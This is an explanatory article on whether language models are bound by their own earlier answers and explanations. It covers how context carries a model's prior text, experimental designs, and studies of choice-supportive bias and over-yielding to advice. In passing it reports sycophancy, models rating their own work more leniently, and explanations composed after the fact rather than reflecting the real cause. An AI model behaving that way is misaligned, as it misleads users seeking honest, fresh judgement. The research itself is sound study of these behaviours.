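# Whether a language model is bound by explanations it has written itself

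## How a model's earlier text enters its later answers

A language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, works by continuing text. Suppose a manufacturer asks one to choose between two valve suppliers, Aldern and Brook. The model recommends Aldern and explains in three paragraphs that Aldern's better delivery record is worth its higher price. Later in the same conversation, the manufacturer reports that Aldern has missed two deliveries this month and asks the model to choose again. The model produces its second answer from the text of the conversation, which still includes those three paragraphs.

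The explanation might well tilt the model's second choice a little toward Aldern, since the reasons in it may be good ones, and good reasons ought to count whoever wrote them. The more important question is whether the same three paragraphs would have as much effect if a colleague had written them in a memo and the buyer had pasted it into the conversation. If so, the model is responding to the reasons, but if its own paragraphs weigh more than the identical memo, something besides the reasons is influencing it, and a buyer who wants a fresh judgement has cause to worry. Psychologists have theories of why people stay consistent with what they have said, but for a language model the inquiry has to start with how earlier text gets into a later answer.

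### Tokens, turns and chance

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes how each token is produced. The tokens so far determine the model's internal state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule uses the scores to pick one. That token is added to the history, and the process repeats. The context is all the text available to the model at a given step: the operator's instructions, the buyer's messages, any pasted documents, and the model's own replies so far. The model's trained parameters don't change during the conversation, so an early event can affect a later answer only through the context.

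The model therefore keeps no separate memory of having written the case for Aldern. If two contexts match token for token, the model is in the same state in both, even if it wrote the three paragraphs in one and a person typed them in the other. Authorship can affect its later answers only through traces in the context, such as a label attributing the paragraphs to the model or wording more typical of this model than of a human colleague.

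The labels come from the division of a conversation into turns. A user turn holds the other party's words, and an assistant turn holds the words presented as the model's own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this layout in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked models which of two latitudes belongs to a given city, then sent a second prompt. It contained the original question as a user turn, the model's answer as an assistant turn, and a new user turn that reported a fictitious model's answer and asked for a final choice. The model received all of this as one stretch of text.

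The developer's software usually keeps the record of a conversation. According to *Multi-round Conversation*, a guide from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the company's servers do not store earlier messages, so the developer must send the whole history with every request. *Using the Messages API*, the equivalent guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the same default and adds that developers can write earlier assistant messages themselves. Experimenters can therefore choose what a model sees of its earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues, for instance, showed the model its first answer in half of their conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the other half.

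Prefilled text is text that an experimenter places in the assistant turn as if the model had written it. Anthropic uses "prefill" more narrowly, for an unfinished assistant message at the end of the conversation, which the model then continues. For example, a prefill that ends in an open bracket makes the model write the letter of a multiple-choice answer next. Claude models up to version 4.5 accept this kind of prefill, and newer ones return an error. The supplier experiment still works on the newer models, because an experimenter can insert a complete assistant turn that argues for Aldern and follow it with a new question.

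The rule that picks a token can take the one with the highest score. More often it samples, drawing a token at random with better odds for higher scores. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the highest-scoring token, which is always chosen when the temperature is zero.

A model's second answer can differ from its first through random sampling alone. If a model picks Aldern in 80 per cent of draws, two draws will disagree 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) even when nothing happens between them. Experimenters need to know this background rate before they conclude that an explanation made a model keep its answer. Kumaran and colleagues, who sampled at a temperature of 1.0, therefore included a condition in which the model had neither its first answer nor any advice in context. Any switching in that condition came from chance and from small differences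 in the wording of the prompt.

Experimenters can no longer always turn off random sampling. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's newer models accept only the default sampling temperature, and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes a mode in which the temperature setting has no effect. With such models, experimenters have to run the same conversation many times and compare rates.

Chance also limits what an explanation can tell a reader. Shkolnikov imagines a game in which a model agrees to choose a secret number between 1 and 10, answers several questions, and is then asked to reveal the number. If the temperature is zero until the last reply and above zero for that reply, repeated games can end in different numbers even though the model was in the same state in all of them until it answered, so no game had its own number before then. He applies the same caution to reasons. If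 a model picks Aldern and then explains why, the pick is already in its context when it writes the explanation, and the explanation may be a rationale composed afterwards rather than a report of what produced the choice. Even an inaccurate explanation can influence the next choice, because it is in the context.

### What stays in context between turns

A model's visible replies remain part of its input as long as the developer's software keeps sending them, which it normally does. So the model's case for Aldern is usually still there when the buyer comes back with news.

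Many current models also write hidden reasoning, which is working text that comes before the visible reply. A rationale, or explanation, is different: it gives the model's stated reasons for a choice in text that others can read later. Providers differ in how much of the hidden reasoning they show. DeepSeek returns the working text to the developer along with the answer. Anthropic releases at most a summary written by a separate model, and OpenAI also withholds the raw text.

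Providers commonly used to remove hidden reasoning once a turn was over. According to an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, the company's servers stripped it out, so later turns contained only the visible conversation. Much of the industry has since moved toward keeping it. Anthropic made the change with Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps all its earlier reasoning by default. So do later Opus models, Sonnet models from 4.6 on, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, still lose their reasoning when the user writes again.

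By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 carry over only the visible text from previous turns, while GPT-5.6 models also receive the available reasoning. Developers can choose either option on models that support both. According to Google's *Thought Signatures*, the equivalent change came with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but the model receives earlier reasoning only if the developer sends back the encrypted records of it that came with earlier replies. DeepSeek's V4 models leave earlier reasoning out of the next turn unless the model used a tool, such as a weather lookup, in which case the reasoning must be kept.

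Two assistants that show the buyer the same transcript may therefore be working from different material. One has only its polished case for Aldern, while the other also has the reasoning that led there, perhaps including a passage where it nearly chose Brook. Doubts left in the context might make switching easier, but a long chain of steps towards Aldern might make it harder, so it is hard to guess which assistant would switch more quickly. Anyone who reads only the visible transcript to find out why the model didn't switch will miss that reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI provide at most a summary of it.

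Retention of hidden reasoning also complicates experiments. Suppose a researcher moves the three paragraphs from the assistant turn to a memo in a user turn, and the model then sticks to Aldern less often. If the original conversation contained hidden reasoning and the new one does not, the researcher has changed two things at once.

Editing a transcript can also have side effects. On its newest models, Anthropic checks whether everything before a stretch of hidden reasoning is unchanged. If someone has altered an earlier message, the system either rejects the request or drops the reasoning that followed the alteration. OpenAI removes such reasoning from GPT-6.2 onwards, and Google Cloud silently leaves mismatched reasoning out of the context. Under the providers' stated rules, these checks cover only the text before each piece of reasoning, so a researcher who rewrites only the visible case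 for Aldern may leave in place the hidden reasoning just before it. The model would then have both its original reasoning and an explanation it did not write. Researchers can avoid these problems by removing hidden reasoning from every version of the conversation or by using a model that writes none.

Ordinary software also mixes up authorship, outside experiments. When an application switches from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 partway through a conversation, the visible replies stay in the assistant turns but the hidden reasoning drops out. Opus 5.5 then continues from an explanation that another model wrote but that the conversation presents as its own. Conversely, Anthropic recommends that developers condense very long conversations into a summary and start again with that summary in a user turn, so a model's own reasons for choosing Aldern may be presented to it as someone else's.

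### Choices, log-odds and confidence

To say how far an explanation has moved a model, one needs a measure of its leaning that is finer than the name of a supplier. The scores for the possible next tokens provide one. Suppose the model must reply with a single token, A for Aldern or B for Brook. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the two scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(A) = exp(x_A / τ) / [exp(x_A / τ) + exp(x_B / τ)]

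Here x_A and x_B are the scores and τ is a temperature, which stretches or shrinks the gap between them. The log-odds of A are the natural logarithm of its odds, p(A) / p(B). With two options, they equal (x_A − x_B) / τ. A positive value means Aldern is more likely, a negative value means Brook is more likely, and zero means an even split.

If a model gives Aldern a probability of 0.80 before the news about the missed deliveries and 0.60 after it, the odds fall from 4 to 1.5 and the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.41, a shift of −0.98. Log-odds are useful because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Adding one unit moves a model from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98. Someone who compared percentage points would conclude that the explanation had hardly affected the model that started at 0.95, even though it had shifted the balance between the two scores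 by the same amount in both cases.

Confidence read from token probabilities uses the same formula, but with a temperature chosen to make confidence match the model's actual rate of correct answers. Kumaran and colleagues applied this to the answer-letter scores of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and found that τ = 3.3 gave the best match on the latitude questions. The model still sampled its tokens at temperature 1.0, so its calibrated confidence in an answer can be far from its probability of choosing that answer. If the score for A exceeds the score for B by 3.3, the model will choose A in about 96 per cent of draws, but its calibrated confidence in A is only 73 per cent.

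A model that reasons before it answers has usually named the supplier by the time it reaches the letter, so the probability of the letter is likely to be close to 1 even if the decision was finely balanced. For such models, the share of repeated runs that end in Aldern is a better guide.

An explanation may affect a model's later choice without affecting its later confidence rating, or the reverse. The model whose confidence in Aldern drops from 0.80 to 0.60 is still more likely to choose Aldern, but a much smaller drop, from 0.52 to 0.48, makes Brook the more likely choice. For this reason, Kumaran and colleagues measured the two separately. They counted a change of mind whenever the final answer differed from the first, and they tracked confidence in the model's first choice even in runs where it went on to choose the other option.

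A model asked to state its confidence in words generates new text, such as "85 per cent", in answer to a different question from "which supplier?" That text also enters the context, where it can affect whatever comes next. Reading the scores avoids this, since a researcher can record how strongly the model favoured its first answer and then leave both the answer and the confidence out of the next prompt. Kumaran and colleagues point out that this is impossible with human participants, who remember having answered. A high rating for Aldern after the bad news, whether stated or read from the scores, would not establish that the model would order from Aldern again. To find that out, the buyer would have to ask it to choose, and more than once.

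## What counts as being bound by one's own explanation

According to Shkolnikov's description of how models produce tokens, a model will give Aldern the same probability in two conversations that match token for token, even if it wrote the case for Aldern in one and an experimenter prefilled it in the other. That makes it hard to say what being bound by one's own explanation could mean for a model. A person who has argued for Aldern can remember doing so after losing the memo, and the memory may make it embarrassing to change their mind. If language models hold more firmly to rationales they wrote than to others, the cause must be some feature of the context that usually accompanies the model's own writing.

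This argument requires an exact match, and identical visible words are not enough. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation software that inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a clue to who had written the text, and removing them changed how often models disowned such messages. Hardware also adds some noise, but this noise contains no information about who wrote the text. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) ran the same prompts twice with random sampling switched off. On difficult questions that the model had answered correctly the first time, about 5 per cent of its second answers were wrong.

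The argument also clarifies a caveat that researchers often attach to inserted text. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a Yes or a No in the assistant turn and measured how the model answered a different question afterwards. He warns that answers the model generates itself might have different effects. An inserted answer and a generated one can't differ in their effects if the whole context is the same. But they can occur in different cases, because a model that generates its own answers says Yes mostly where it already leans towards Yes.

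### What "having written it" can mean

The simplest candidate for what makes a text the model's own is its placement in the assistant turn, which labels it as such. A model's own text also uses wording that the model would probably produce. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether such wording matters without the label. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to 20 prompts, some its own and some by four other models, in an assistant turn, in a user turn and with no turn markers. They measured the entropy of its next-token predictions, which is close to zero when the model is almost certain of the next token and rises as it spreads probability over more tokens. Entropy was lower for the model's own text in all three formats, and the gap was widest in the assistant turn. When five models read one another's answers, each had its lowest entropy on its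 own answers. The base version of Llama, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such gap, and neither did the smallest models.

So models do respond differently to their own text, even when it appears in someone else's turn, but this doesn't show that they stick to what the text recommends. Entropy measures certainty about the next token, and a model could be very sure of every word while writing a sentence that switches from Aldern to Brook.

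How typical a text is also depends on what comes before it. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a model to describe haggis, took openings it produced, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after an open request to think of a food. Entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same openings followed the original request. The model had written the openings itself, but they no longer fitted what it had been about to write in response to the new request.

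Retained hidden reasoning might also explain why a model treats its own rationale differently from a pasted copy, which comes without that reasoning. The reasoning might include a price comparison that never reached the visible reply. It would then influence the model as additional evidence, just as it would if someone else had put it there. Not every effect of this kind depends on hidden reasoning, however. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models still judged their own work more favorably after the researchers removed the reasoning.

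The last candidate is selection. A model argues for Aldern mostly in cases where it already favours Aldern, so it will tend to choose Aldern again in those cases even if its explanation has no influence. Models will therefore often repeat the choices they have explained, and counting these repeats shows very little about whether the explanations had any effect.

A model shows self-commitment when its later choices shift towards its own earlier answer or rationale more than they would if the same content came from another source. Armstrong uses the term more loosely, for the whole difference between a model's second answers after an inserted "Yes" and after an inserted "No". His design has no condition in which somebody else gives the "Yes", so his measure includes any effect a "Yes" in the conversation would have regardless of who gave it.

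### A design with five conditions

Researchers can separate these influences by independently varying who wrote the rationale and whose turn it appears in, as Khullar and colleagues did in their experiments on self-review. In the supplier case, either the model or another author would write the rationale, and it would appear either in the assistant turn or in a user turn as a colleague's memo. A fifth condition would have no rationale. Every rationale would argue for Aldern. The buyer would then report the missed deliveries and ask for a choice. The researcher would repeat each conversation many times to estimate p, the probability that the model picks Aldern.

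The exposure effect is the change caused by having a rationale in context at all, whoever wrote it. The cleanest estimate uses another author's text in the user turn, where nothing suggests that it belongs to the model:

exposure = p(other, user) − p(none)

The placement effect is the change caused by moving the same words from the user turn to the assistant turn. It has one value for the model's own words and one for another author's:

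placement, own words = p(own, assistant) − p(own, user)

placement, other's words = p(other, assistant) − p(other, user)

The origin effect is the change caused by the text being the model's own product, with its placement held fixed:

origin, assistant turn = p(own, assistant) − p(other, assistant)

origin, user turn = p(own, user) − p(other, user)

Finally, the interaction shows whether placement matters more for the model's own words than for someone else's. It is a difference of differences:

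interaction = [p(own, assistant) − p(own, user)] − [p(other, assistant) − p(other, user)]

Self-commitment to a rationale is the placement effect for explanations the model wrote itself, because that comparison keeps the content the same and changes only who appears to have written it.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the model picks Aldern with probability 0.50 when it has no rationale in context, and otherwise as follows:

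| Invented probabilities of choosing Aldern | User turn | Assistant turn |
|---|---|---|
| Another author's rationale | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| The model's own rationale | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Self-commitment, the model's attachment to its own words, accounts for 14 of the 26 percentage points between the ordinary conversation (0.76) and the one that had no rationale (0.50). A researcher who compared only these two conversations might attribute the whole difference to it. Another 10 points come from exposure to a rationale, since a colleague's memo has that effect too, and 2 come from the model's own wording, which is slightly more effective even under a colleague's name.

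Moving another author's rationale into the assistant turn adds 6 points, so 6 of those 14 points would arise for any text in that position, including a forgery. The other 8 are the interaction, which appears only when the model wrote the text and the text is presented as its own. If the interaction were zero, a forged explanation would gain as much from being in the assistant turn as a genuine one. Self-commitment can also be negative, if a model gives its own words less weight than the same words from a colleague.

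The closest existing test with written reasons covers only the bottom row of the table. Ni showed a model its own worked answer to an exam question, presented either as its previous turn or as another participant's solution, and then gave it bad advice. He detected no difference between the two conditions in how often the model kept its answer, but his data could not rule out a five-point difference.

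Effects of this size take many runs to detect. With the invented probabilities, the standard error of the interaction is about 9 points for 100 independent runs per condition, which is larger than the interaction, and about 3 points for 1,000. The researcher also needs many different supplier cases, because repeated runs with the same three paragraphs could show only how the model treats those paragraphs.

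A rationale might also raise the probability of Aldern without making the model any less responsive to the missed deliveries. To test for that, the researcher has to run each conversation with and without the bad news and compare how much the probability drops. Ni does the equivalent by measuring the effect of advice when an earlier answer is in context and subtracting its effect when there is none.

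The result can depend on the scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the news lowers the probability of Aldern from 0.80 to 0.50 when the model has no explanation, and from 0.96 to 0.76 when it has its own. The drop is 30 points without the explanation and 20 with it, so the explanation seems to have reduced the effect of the news. In log-odds, however, the drop is 1.39 without the explanation and 2.03 with it, so the news had a larger effect when the model had its explanation. Researchers should report both scales and be wary of any conclusion that holds on only one.

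### Other explanations, and how to test for them

If a model's own memo is more convincing than the other author's, the origin effect will be positive even if the model has no attachment to what it wrote. Self-commitment doesn't have this problem because it compares identical words. For the origin effect, researchers can separate quality from attachment by having several models write rationales and read one another's, as Asvin G. and Lindsey did with five models, because a good rationale should influence every reader.

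A subtler problem is that a model's own rationale is likely to emphasize the considerations that most influence that model. It could then be the most persuasive text for that model but not for other readers. Researchers can limit this by giving both authors the same list of reasons to use.

The source can also matter because a colleague who has separately concluded that Aldern is better provides a second opinion, which the model's own earlier paragraphs do not. A sensible reader might therefore give the colleague's memo more weight, which would lower the measured self-commitment. A note saying that the colleague saw the same files reduces this effect, but the colleague would still have judged them independently. The model could therefore be somewhat attached to its own explanation even if the measured result is near zero.

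A simpler possibility is that the model repeats the supplier's name from its previous turn without reconsidering anything. Kumaran and colleagues checked for this by planting wrong answers to a very easy question, which of two numbers is even, and found that the model abandoned them far more often than its own correct ones. That rules out copying on a task where the right answer is obvious, but it is weaker evidence about a close choice between two suppliers. When the rationale is written out, a researcher can also test for copying by deleting the closing recommendation and swapping the letters that stand for the suppliers before the second choice. Ni kept option letters out of his written arguments, so the same text could be used with the options in any order.

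Familiar wording might make a rationale seem more credible. Comparing the two user-turn conditions gives an estimate of this effect, which is 2 points in the example. But familiarity may have a larger effect in the assistant turn, where Asvin G. and Lindsey found the widest gap in entropy, so it could also explain part of the interaction. Having another model reword the rationale while keeping all its reasons would help settle whether it does. When Wang and colleagues reworded inserted reasoning in this way, Anthropic's models became much better at recognising it as foreign, but the rewording had little consistent effect on whether models abandoned the position it argued for. This suggests that recognising a text and following it are at least partly separate.

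Moving a rationale to another turn can also change its position relative to the question. Ni tested the effect of position with a note that recommended a wrong answer and gave a persuasive but false argument for it. The model got about 1 per cent of the questions wrong without the note, 67 per cent when the note came before the question, and 40 per cent when it came after the answer options. The error rate changed by only a few points when the note moved between the system message (where operators put their instructions) and the top of the user's message, which kept its position relative to the question the same. The supplier experiment should therefore put the rationale at the same point in every condition, between the suppliers' files and the news.

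The condition without a rationale needs some care, because extra text may itself change the error rate. Ni found that adding a paragraph of everyday sentences about fog and soup to a misleading note lowered the error rate by 4 to 7 points. The researcher should therefore run a version of the fifth condition in which irrelevant text of the same length replaces the rationale.

### Who chooses the side

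Selection biases the results most when a researcher compares conversations in which the model argued for Aldern with others in which it argued for Brook. The five-condition design largely avoids this because every condition uses the same case, with the same initial leaning. But if the model always argues for the supplier it prefers, it may already choose that supplier 95 per cent of the time, which leaves little room to detect an effect. The buyer also can't learn from the experiment whether an explanation would hold the model to a position it had reached by accident.

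Assigning the side at random deals with both problems. The researcher has the model argue for Aldern in half the runs and for Brook in the other half, then counts how often it later chooses the side it argued for. The model's initial leaning cancels out. Suppose it picks Aldern 70 per cent of the time with no rationale. If writing a rationale had no effect, it would match the assigned side 70 per cent of the time in the Aldern half and 30 per cent in the Brook half, which averages 50 per cent. Any excess over 50 per cent comes from having the rationale in context.

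The drawback is that half the rationales are now ones the model would have been unlikely to write without being told to. If the instruction to argue for Brook stays in the conversation, the model has evidence that the case for Brook was assigned. If the researcher deletes the instruction, the model appears to have argued unprompted for the supplier it is less likely to choose, and the rationale is as out of place as the opening about haggis.

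Wang and colleagues measured how models react to text of this kind. They collected everyday preferences, such as indie games over blockbusters, and kept those that a model expressed consistently across seven phrasings of the question. Then they inserted text in the model's voice for or against its usual preference. In all eight models they tested, the odds of abandoning the inserted position were 6.5 to 32 times higher when it went against that preference. Models often abandoned the position without recognising that they hadn't written the text. When the insertion was a complete earlier turn, Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted position but still claimed the text as its own in 28 per cent of trials. A random-assignment experiment may therefore find weak self-commitment because half its rationales go against the model's preferences. Researchers should report the results separately for the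 sides the model favours and disfavours.

A compromise is to use questions on which the model is almost evenly split, so that chance determines which side it argues for. If the model recommends Aldern in 60 per cent of draws from the same prompt, the other 40 per cent will contain arguments for Brook that it wrote without being told which side to take. All the draws start from the same state, so no hidden preference separates the runs that recommended Aldern from those that recommended Brook. Ni's replay experiment relied mainly on questions of this sort, which the model had answered correctly in three to five of seven screening attempts. However, results from such questions apply only to close calls, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer.

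### Anchoring, sycophancy and a taste for one's own style

People who have just seen a number tend to give estimates close to it, even if the number came from a roulette wheel. Psychologists call this anchoring, and a model that leans towards Aldern because the name is prominent in the conversation would be doing something similar. This influence doesn't depend on who wrote the name, so it is part of the exposure effect and cancels out when the researcher compares results with the same words placed in different turns.

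Khullar and colleagues describe another way to isolate this effect, using multiple-choice questions. The model rates every option, chooses one, and rates them all again. If any option's rating would have risen equally when that option was presented as the choice, the cause is anchoring. Only an extra rise for the option the model actually chose is evidence of something beyond anchoring. Kumaran and colleagues tested the same thing by relabelling a model's visible answer as another model's, and the model was no longer reluctant to abandon it.

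Sycophancy is a tendency to agree with the user. Armstrong distinguishes it from self-commitment by the source of the pressure, which is the user's views in sycophancy and the model's own earlier output in self-commitment. If the buyer now seems to want Brook, sycophancy pulls the model towards Brook and self-commitment pulls it towards Aldern. But if the buyer had praised the original recommendation, both would pull it towards Aldern, and a reader couldn't tell from the transcript which was responsible. So in an experiment, the buyer should express no opinion.

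Sycophancy can also distort the comparison between turns, because a rationale in a user turn may look like the user's own view. Suppose deference to the buyer raised the invented 0.62 for the model's words in the user turn to 0.72. Measured self-commitment would fall from 14 points to 4, even though the model treated its own turn exactly as before. Attributing the memo to a colleague with no stake in the decision reduces this risk, but the colleague's standing also matters. In Ni's experiments, signing a misleading note as a professor or the session organiser, rather than as another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points, or about 25 if the note included an argument. A careful researcher would try several signatures before trusting a small difference between turns.

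A model that prefers its own style will favour the memo that sounds like its own writing, whichever supplier the memo recommends. Khullar and colleagues exclude this preference from their experiments by keeping the text the same and changing only how they present it. In the supplier design, the preference can appear without an assistant turn, as in the 2-point difference between 0.60 and 0.62, where both memos carry a colleague's name.

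## Sticking to an answer because it is one's own

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Kumaran and colleagues describe two examples. In one experiment, people watched moving dots, made a two-way decision about their direction, and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the side they had picked. In other research, people who chose between two appealing options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less.

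One theory of the dots result is that people commit to a choice and stop keeping track of the alternatives, which saves mental effort and keeps their judgements consistent. It isn't obvious why a language model would do the same, since it processes the whole question again every time it answers. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues used memory and evaluation tasks adapted from human studies to look for the bias in 19 models. Kumaran and colleagues used the questions about city latitudes.

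### The latitude experiment

Each question offered two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50 per cent above or below the true one, and Gemma 3 12B picked the right one about 76 per cent of the time. The second prompt either showed or hid the model's first answer. It also gave the accuracy of the fictitious adviser, supposedly another model trained on the same data, as 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent. The adviser's answer matched the model's first answer, differed from it, or was blanked out. Together, these variations made 36 versions of the second prompt.

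Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions in every version. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and a small DeepSeek chat model answered 500, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, answered 150. The two OpenAI models got harder questions, whose options were closer together, because GPT-4o had scored 93 per cent on the original set.

Tests of how models handle pushback usually don't hide the model's first answer. In *Firm or Fickle?*, for example, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) followed up correct answers with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that most people disagree, while the first answer stayed visible in the conversation. This design cannot show whether a model holds firm because it knows the answer or because it has already given one.

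Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent when it was visible. Most of this gap comes from trials with opposing advice, where the rates were 85.0 and 39.2 per cent. When the adviser agreed, the model hardly ever switched in either condition. When the adviser's answer was blank, the model never switched if its first answer was visible and switched in about 12 per cent of trials if it was hidden, a figure inferred from the averages.

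Three other models showed the same tendency:

| Model | Fall in changes of mind when the answer was visible, all advice | Changes under opposing advice, answer hidden | Changes under opposing advice, answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% |

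GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. Seeing its first answer cut its rate of switching from 35.2 per cent to 0.7 when the adviser's answer was blank, but reduced it very little when the adviser disagreed. The researchers attribute this small reduction to a ceiling effect, since GPT-4o switched so readily under opposing advice. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the reduction was also small in log-odds, at about 0.3 compared with 2.2 for Gemma 3 12B. Seeing its earlier answer can therefore make a model less likely to switch at random without making it much harder to persuade.

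The DeepSeek model switched more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2 per cent) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7 per cent). The researchers concluded that the model could not follow advice in this set-up and did not analyse it further.

Seeing the first answer also raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in it by 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1, after allowing for the advice. When the model received no advice, its confidence was almost exactly right on average with the answer hidden and 0.21 too high with the answer visible. Seeing the answer gave the model no new evidence about the city, because the answer was a single letter drawn from scores that the model could compute again from the question. The case may be different for an answer that took real work.

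The confidence result is not fully independent of the switching result, because both depend on the scores for the two answer letters. If making an answer visible raises its letter's score, confidence will increase and switching will decrease. The bias is still real, but the experiment provides no separate evidence that the model had come to believe its answer was more likely to be true.

Gemma 3 12B switched answers more often as the adviser's stated accuracy rose, both when it could see its own answer and when that answer was hidden. The researchers found no significant difference in this relationship between the two conditions. Showing the model its answer seems to have raised the amount of opposition needed to make it switch, while leaving it about as sensitive to the quality of that opposition.

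### Copying, context and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues planted wrong answers in the test with even numbers, and the results count against simple copying. The model changed 74.5 per cent of the planted answers and 8.8 per cent of its own correct ones. It still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, on a question it never missed unaided. The visible letter may not be the only cause, since the average includes trials in which the adviser also recommended the wrong number.

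Another possibility is that text in the conversation outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The first answer is in context, whereas the model has to recall the latitude from training. The researchers removed this difference by inventing 400 cities with four-letter names and listing their latitudes in the prompt. Accuracy was about the same as before, at 76.0 per cent. The model changed its answer in 33.2 per cent of trials when that answer was hidden and 17.2 per cent when it was visible. The paper's main text reports no significant difference between this gap and the original one, but a figure caption describes this gap as significantly lower. Either way, most of the bias remains when the answer and the facts are both in context.

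The third explanation is that seeing an answer makes the model stick to it, whoever gave it. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the original answer came from another model, it changed the answer in 31.3 per cent of trials when the answer was hidden and 33.2 per cent when it was visible. The difference was not significant. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own.

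The strength of this test depends on where the relabelled answer appeared in the conversation. The paper's supplement gives the new wording of the second user message, which attributes the answer "above" to another model of similar size. It lists no change to the earlier turns, so the answer presumably stayed in the assistant turn, where the layout still presented it as the model's own. If so, the model no longer stuck to the same letter in the same place once a sentence in the user turn attributed it to another model. That is good evidence against anchoring, which should occur regardless of the attribution.

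The test doesn't measure the effect of placement, because no text moved between turns. It suggests that an answer's being in the assistant turn is not enough to bind a model to it when other text contradicts that turn, but it can't show what the assistant turn does when nothing contradicts it. In the main experiment, the answer was in the assistant turn and the user message called it "your original answer", so either cue could have produced the bias. The evidence on the effect of stated authorship is mixed, since Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written something did not by itself make it a more lenient reviewer.

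The new message changed more than the stated author of the first answer. It said the source's accuracy was unknown, which is a reason to discount the answer, whereas the original prompt didn't mention the accuracy of the model's own answer. It also invited the model to change another model's answer instead of its own. A cleaner test would describe the other model as being as accurate as the one tested. A model of similar size would presumably get about three in four of these questions right, so its answer deserved some weight, but the tested model seems to have given it none.

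### Giving way too easily

In the same data, the models were also too easily swayed by disagreement. To show this, Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose the model's confidence in option b is c, and an adviser with accuracy r says the answer is a. The model's confidence in b should then become

(1 − r)c / [(1 − r)c + r(1 − c)]

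If the model starts at 0.75 and the adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, its confidence in b should fall to 0.56, so it should still choose b. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B changed its confidence by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. Here, an overreaction of that size would lower its confidence in b to about 0.27, and it would switch to a.

The model handled agreement much better, moving only 1.1 times as far as it should have. Gemma 3 27B overreacted to disagreement by a factor of 3.4 and GPT-4o by 2.4, but both were also close to correct when the adviser agreed. Kumaran and colleagues argue that this asymmetry is hard to explain as sycophancy, which should make a model overvalue agreement as well. They still suspect that training on human preferences, which can teach a model to defer, contributes to the asymmetry.

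The clearest cases involve an adviser with a stated accuracy of 50 per cent. On a question with two options, this is no better than chance, so the formula leaves confidence unchanged. Yet when Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer and its confidence in that answer was below 0.77, it usually switched to the option the adviser recommended. This threshold rose to 0.92 for advisers with 60 per cent accuracy and 0.96 for those with 70 per cent. The model nearly always switched when its confidence was just below the threshold, and mostly kept its first answer when its confidence was just above it.

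Stubbornness and over-yielding can coexist because they respond to different parts of the context. A visible first answer pushes confidence up, and an opposing opinion pushes it down too far. When both are present, they partly cancel. The table shows how far each model's average confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian value:

| Model | Answer visible, no advice | Answer hidden, opposing advice | Answer visible, opposing advice |
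|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.21 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.14 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | +0.14 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Gemma 3 27B looks almost perfectly rational in the last column only because two large errors nearly cancel. Hiding its first answer exposes one of them. Even when Gemma 3 12B could see its answer, its reaction to disagreement was twice as strong as it should have been, after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer.

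How readily a model changes its mind is weak evidence of whether it favours its own answer. GPT-4o abandoned a visible answer in more than four out of five trials with opposing advice, and those trials alone would not reveal that it was biased towards its own choices. In the supplier case, a model that switches to Brook as soon as the buyer mentions a colleague's doubts may still have given too much weight to its own recommendation of Aldern, but even more to the doubts.

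### Newer models and contrary results

These figures come from the July 2025 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the paper in 2026. The models are now old, but several 2026 experiments test parts of the finding on newer ones. Ni cites one by Ni and Zou, in which an AI agent adopted a majority's wrong answer nearly twice as often when the researchers hid its own earlier answer.

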